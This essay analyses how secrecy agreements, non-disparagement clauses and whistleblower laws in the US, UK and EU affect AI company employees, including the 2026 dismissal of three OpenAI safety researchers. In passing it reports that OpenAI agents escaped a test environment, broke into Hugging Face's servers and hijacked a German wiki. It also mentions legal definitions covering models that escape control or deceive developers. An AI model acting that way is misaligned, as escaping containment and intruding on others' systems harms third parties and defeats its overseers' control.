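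Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams shows how private enforcement can work. Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, promised in a 2017 severance agreement not to disparage the company. Her memoir *Careless People* appeared on 11 March 2025. A day later, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it, to stop publishing it to the extent she could, and to make no further disparaging remarks. The arbitrator found that Meta would probably win on the contract, and did not have to find that the book was false or revealed secrets.

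The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, and the book became a bestseller that she could not promote. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had so far not had to pay anything.

This outcome is milder than Marchetti's in one way, because readers got the whole text. But the arbitrator restrained criticism that Haynsworth would have allowed, without asking whether any of it was confidential. An arbitrator is not a government official, so the order was not a prior restraint in the constitutional sense, though its effect on her was much the same. US courts can set aside arbitrators' decisions only on narrow grounds.

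### What the employee stands to lose

The Supreme Court majority justified taking Snepp's book profits partly because the remedy could not exceed what he had gained from the breach. Taking vested equity fails that test, because employees earn it through years of work and its value has nothing to do with what they later say. Kokotajlo put his at risk just by declining to sign, before he had published anything that could have broken the agreement. *Snepp* therefore does not support this kind of forfeiture.

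A company might find more support in business law. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's highest court allowed a partnership to withhold deferred payments from former partners who joined competitors, because they had agreed to that condition, and it declined to review whether the condition was reasonable. But the partners were sophisticated parties who had accepted the term before they left, and the case was about competition, so a court might well treat a threat meant to deter criticism differently. Courts also refuse to enforce sums that punish a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes, although the Delaware court did not treat a condition on payment as such a penalty.

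OpenAI's exit agreement, like Marchetti's exit oath, may also have lacked consideration. OpenAI offered to let people keep equity they had already earned, and under the traditional rule a promise to do what one already owes is not consideration. OpenAI could have answered that its incorporation documents gave it the power to cancel that equity, so giving up the power counted as consideration. That answer depends on OpenAI having had the power, and Altman weakened it when he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".

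The other two agreements do not have this weakness. DeepMind's staff got their jobs in exchange for signing, as Marchetti had in 1955, and Wynn-Williams signed as part of a severance deal. If those clauses are unenforceable, it must be because of what they forbid.

### The best case for each side

AI companies have secrets that justify strict contracts. A competitor can save months of work by learning which training methods succeeded and which failed. Model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training, are more sensitive because anyone who copies them can run the model, and the company cannot get them back. Haynsworth's preference for preventing leaks over punishing them suits such secrets. His warning about items that look trivial also applies, since a rival could learn a lot from a remark about the size of a training run.

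Companies also need candour, and researchers may describe a model's failures less frankly in internal messages if they expect a colleague to publish them. This is a serious argument for keeping internal documents confidential. People worried about AI risk have reason to accept it, since a laboratory that stops writing down its failures is harder to make safe. It is a much weaker argument for banning criticism, because a former employee can call a company reckless without quoting a colleague or revealing how a model works.

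The critics' best reply is that Haynsworth deferred to a system that AI companies lack. Officials classify information under a President's executive order with published criteria, and the current order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Officials often ignore such limits, as the cuts to Marchetti's and Immerman's books suggest, but there is at least a rule to cite. A company can define "confidential" in its own contract. The President also answers to voters, and congressional committees oversee the intelligence agencies. Haynsworth's constitutional reason for deferring to the executive does not apply to a company's managers.

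The public also depends heavily on insiders for information about AI risks. "The public wants to know and deserves to know", one DeepMind employee told the *Post*, adding that staff are often the only source. Haynsworth treated insiders' credibility as a reason for secrecy, but when the subject is a danger to the public, that credibility is also a reason to let them speak.

The critics have the better argument on non-disparagement clauses, and the companies have the better argument on NDAs, at least for weights and technical methods. Internal test results that show a model is dangerous are a harder case, because they are confidential but are also what the public would most want to know. *Marchetti* offers little help with them, and the answer depends mainly on whistleblower statutes.

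### AI employees with security clearances

*Marchetti* and *Snepp* apply directly to an AI employee who holds a security clearance and has signed a secrecy agreement with the government. This group is probably growing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google had followed OpenAI and xAI in agreeing to let the US military use its models on classified networks, and some of the engineers who support this work will need clearances.

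The standard government agreement, Standard Form 312, covers contractors' staff as well as officials. Signers promise never to disclose classified information without authorisation. They also assign to the government any royalties from a disclosure that breaks the agreement. This contractual remedy is much like the one in Snepp, but it applies only to prohibited disclosures. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further form that requires prepublication review of writing that might draw on that intelligence.

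Employees make these promises to the United States, so the government would normally bring the case rather than the employer. The promises cover what the employee learned through classified work. An engineer with a clearance who publishes unclassified test results from a commercial chatbot does not break Standard Form 312. To stop the publication, a company would have to rely on its own contract.

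## When may an AI employee speak despite a secrecy agreement?

Statutes in the United States, Britain and the European Union protect some reports even when a contract forbids them. The law forbids retaliation for such a report, called a protected disclosure, if both its content and its recipient qualify. In the US, the report usually has to go to the government or someone inside the company and suggest that somebody broke the law. The second condition can leave AI researchers unprotected, because much of what worries them breaks no law.

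### Federal rules on contracts and trade secrets

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has since 2011 forbidden any action to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The SEC can act against the wording of a contract without showing that it silenced anyone. The rule applies to private companies too, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke it. But it covers only securities law, so a researcher could use it to report that a company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not simply that the model was dangerous.

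The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements loses the right to some damages and legal fees if it later sues the employee. The immunity does not stop an employer from firing the employee, and it is less certain to defeat a claim for breach of contract because the text refers only to trade secret law.

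### California's two statutes

Most leading American AI companies are based in California, where the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee. An employer may not forbid or punish a report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law protects even a mistaken employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation of a statute or regulation.

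The hardest part of a retaliation case is often proving why the company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Since 2024 California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The presumption would help her only if her objections counted as a protected report.

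The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and goes further for a smaller group. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a protected colleague who can deal with the problem. The report must concern either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's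 control.

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents these reports. It also bars them from signing one that prevents the same employees from making reports under the general law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These provisions do not prohibit non-disparagement clauses in general.

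Critics object mainly to how few people qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The sponsor's office, California Senate District 11, presented the bill as a balance between AI's risks and benefits, citing a state working group that recommended "trust, but verify". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted changes to the bill made to address opponents' concerns. Compromise may explain why the law is narrow, but the objection remains that an engineer outside the risk team may be the first to notice a danger.

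The narrow definition matters less than it first seems, though, because SB 53 is a state statute, so any employee who reports a violation of it can rely on section 1102.5. An engineer outside the risk team lacks protection mainly for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Reports that a company has broken SB 53's own rules do not have to meet the catastrophic threshold, although Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above it. New York, by contrast, protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened.

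### Britain and the European Union

British law is more favourable to the employee, both in what they may disclose and to whom. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, any agreement between a worker and an employer is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety (even if the danger is legal), or another listed wrong.

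Disclosures to an employer or an official regulator qualify most easily, but the Act can also protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. The worker must also have already raised the matter, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act provides a separate route for exceptionally serious failures. The lifetime ban on criticism in some DeepMind contracts therefore cannot block a qualifying safety disclosure. It might still cover a former employee's general disapproval of military work, since disapproval alone does not reveal any of the listed wrongs.

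In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and no agreement can waive the rights it grants. The report must concern a breach, but a company that ignores a serious danger may well be in breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The requirement may therefore be less narrow than it sounds when compared with the British test.

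The Directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, if there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Member states enforce these protections through their own employment laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may gain little from them, even when the company sells its model in Europe.

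### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said it fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

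On 9 October OpenAI added that there had been a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details of what each person had done.

The researchers published a letter denying that they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ:

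- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.
- Balesni was working with several companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
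- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes.

The last two accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger protection, and co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues. Koch, Turner and Scorah accuse OpenAI of punishing contact with evaluators just after promising to work with them. They say the company had published no further evidence as of 12 October. In *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Dent (2026) reports that the trio fear a "chilling" effect on colleagues.

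Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that existing law protects California whistleblowers who report internally or go to the government or law enforcement, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He did not say that OpenAI had been right to fire the employees, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

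Bullock's account of the law fits the text of both California statutes. But if the researchers' accounts are accurate, whistleblower law may have little to do with the case. Korbak describes conversations his employer had assigned to him, and Wang describes an accident. California employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, and a loss of trust is usually a lawful reason. The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI was really punishing them for an earlier internal report of a violation or a catastrophic danger, but nothing they are reported to have said quite alleges that.

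### One researcher, three disclosures

The table shows when whistleblower law would protect a researcher who assesses catastrophic risks at a large AI company in California, has no security clearance and speaks without the company's permission.

| What she discloses | Regulator | Internal channel | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Infrastructure details | Only if they point to a violation or a catastrophic danger | Same condition | Not protected | Not protected |
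| (b) An unreported safety incident | Protected if she reasonably believes the company broke the law or the danger is catastrophic; otherwise unclear | Same condition | Not protected | Not protected |
| (c) An opinion that managers neglect safety | Unclear; depends on the facts she gives | Unclear; depends on the facts she gives | Not protected, but an NDA may not forbid it | Not protected, but an NDA may not forbid it |

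A description of the company's servers is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, but it could be if it showed that the company was not securing its model weights as it had publicly said it would, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee could then give the details to the Attorney General in confidence, and the trade secret immunity should cover her. If she gave the same details to a newspaper, they could help a thief, and she would have no protection.

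Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it defines such incidents narrowly. They include, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition may not cover agents that break into another company's servers without hurting anyone. Other laws forbid hacking, but it is uncertain how they apply when nobody told the agents to break in.

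Her opinion that "managers here do not care about safety" reveals no secret, so only a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it. If she has left the company and signed no such agreement, she can say it to anyone. If she still works there, the company can probably fire her for saying it to a reporter, even without such an agreement. Federal labour law protects non-supervisory staff who speak out together about their own working conditions, but it probably does not cover a warning about danger to the public. A report to a regulator is much stronger if it includes facts, such as a test that managers cancelled and the date they cancelled it.

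The evaluator in the table's evaluator column is a private body like METR. The US Commerce Department also tests AI models. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", so telling the department's evaluators about the incident would seem to be protected. If she worked in London, her report of a dangerous incident to a newspaper could be protected too, provided she had raised it with the company first and going public was reasonable.

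### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). They could report internally, to regulators, to law enforcement or to Congress. A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back, with double back pay and damages.

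The bill protects reports of violations of federal law. Its main novelty for private AI staff is that it also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied the test to a police chief's warning that too few officers were patrolling a parkway, a danger much smaller in scale than 50 deaths.

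S. 1792 adds a qualification that the older law lacks. It covers a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to such a danger. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Koch's organisation and a partner think tank, recommends removing these words. It argues that the whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as a defence. The qualification does give staff a reason to let the company fix a problem first, but the objection seems right because a researcher can rarely see everything that managers have done about a risk.

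The bill bars anyone from waiving its rights, so a company could not enforce an NDA against a protected disclosure or use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep the dispute out of court. But the company could still leave an overbroad clause in the contract, and employees who believed the clause was enforceable would stay silent. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, covering any NDA or non-disparagement agreement that someone could reasonably read as prohibiting a report. They also want the remedies to include equity explicitly, since self-reported figures suggest that equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic.

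The bill would not clearly have helped the three OpenAI researchers, because private evaluators are not among the recipients of the reports it protects. It also does not cover an evaluator's staff who discover that a company has misrepresented their test results, unless they count as the company's contractors. It covers only violations of federal law, so reporting a breach of SB 53 would not be enough by itself.

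### Congress in December 2026

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues therefore thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government, describes the defence bill as "almost done", but it is unclear whether the amendment survived the negotiations. S. 1792 itself will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

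Another attempt, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, contained its own whistleblower protections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which raised the question of how much of SB 53 would remain. In July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the draft's sponsors introduced the part on overseeing frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

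Three frontier AI bills were under discussion in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their rules on testing, licensing and liability, and notes that none of them overrides stronger state laws. The comparison does not cover whistleblowers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did not mention them either when they announced their outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but they did promise mandatory incident reporting, which would help whistleblowers indirectly. If federal law required companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, concealing one would break that law, and a California employee who reported the concealment to the government would have a strong claim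 to protection under section 1102.5.

### Should the law protect going public?

Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that an official report would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. Classified information would still be excluded. They argue that without such a rule, employees must either keep to channels that do not work or lose all protection. Under SB 53, for example, employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. This protects the person reporting, but if the Attorney General does nothing, the public may never hear of the danger.

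They also write that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the US, which is an overstatement because federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off overnight flights. The law he relied on excludes the CIA, so it would not have helped Marchetti.

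The main argument for official channels is that publication cannot be undone. A regulator can keep a security flaw secret while the company fixes it, but a newspaper would reveal it to people who would exploit it. A regulator can also demand the company's files, and may learn from them that the company has already dealt with a problem the employee saw only in part. Companies might share less with their own researchers if staff could pass anything to outsiders without consequences.

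These arguments are strong against publishing technical details but much weaker against revealing that an incident happened. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers made it public. It would carry little risk to protect an employee who reports such an incident officially, gets no adequate response, and then makes it public without the technical details. The proposed exception for futility is harder to defend, because almost any disillusioned employee could believe that reporting is pointless.

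Letting employees speak to independent evaluators is a possible compromise, but neither S. 1792 nor California law provides for it. Evaluators can understand technical evidence, and a statute could require them to keep it confidential. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. More employees will then have jobs like Korbak's, and they will run the same risk unless their companies spell out what they may tell the auditors.
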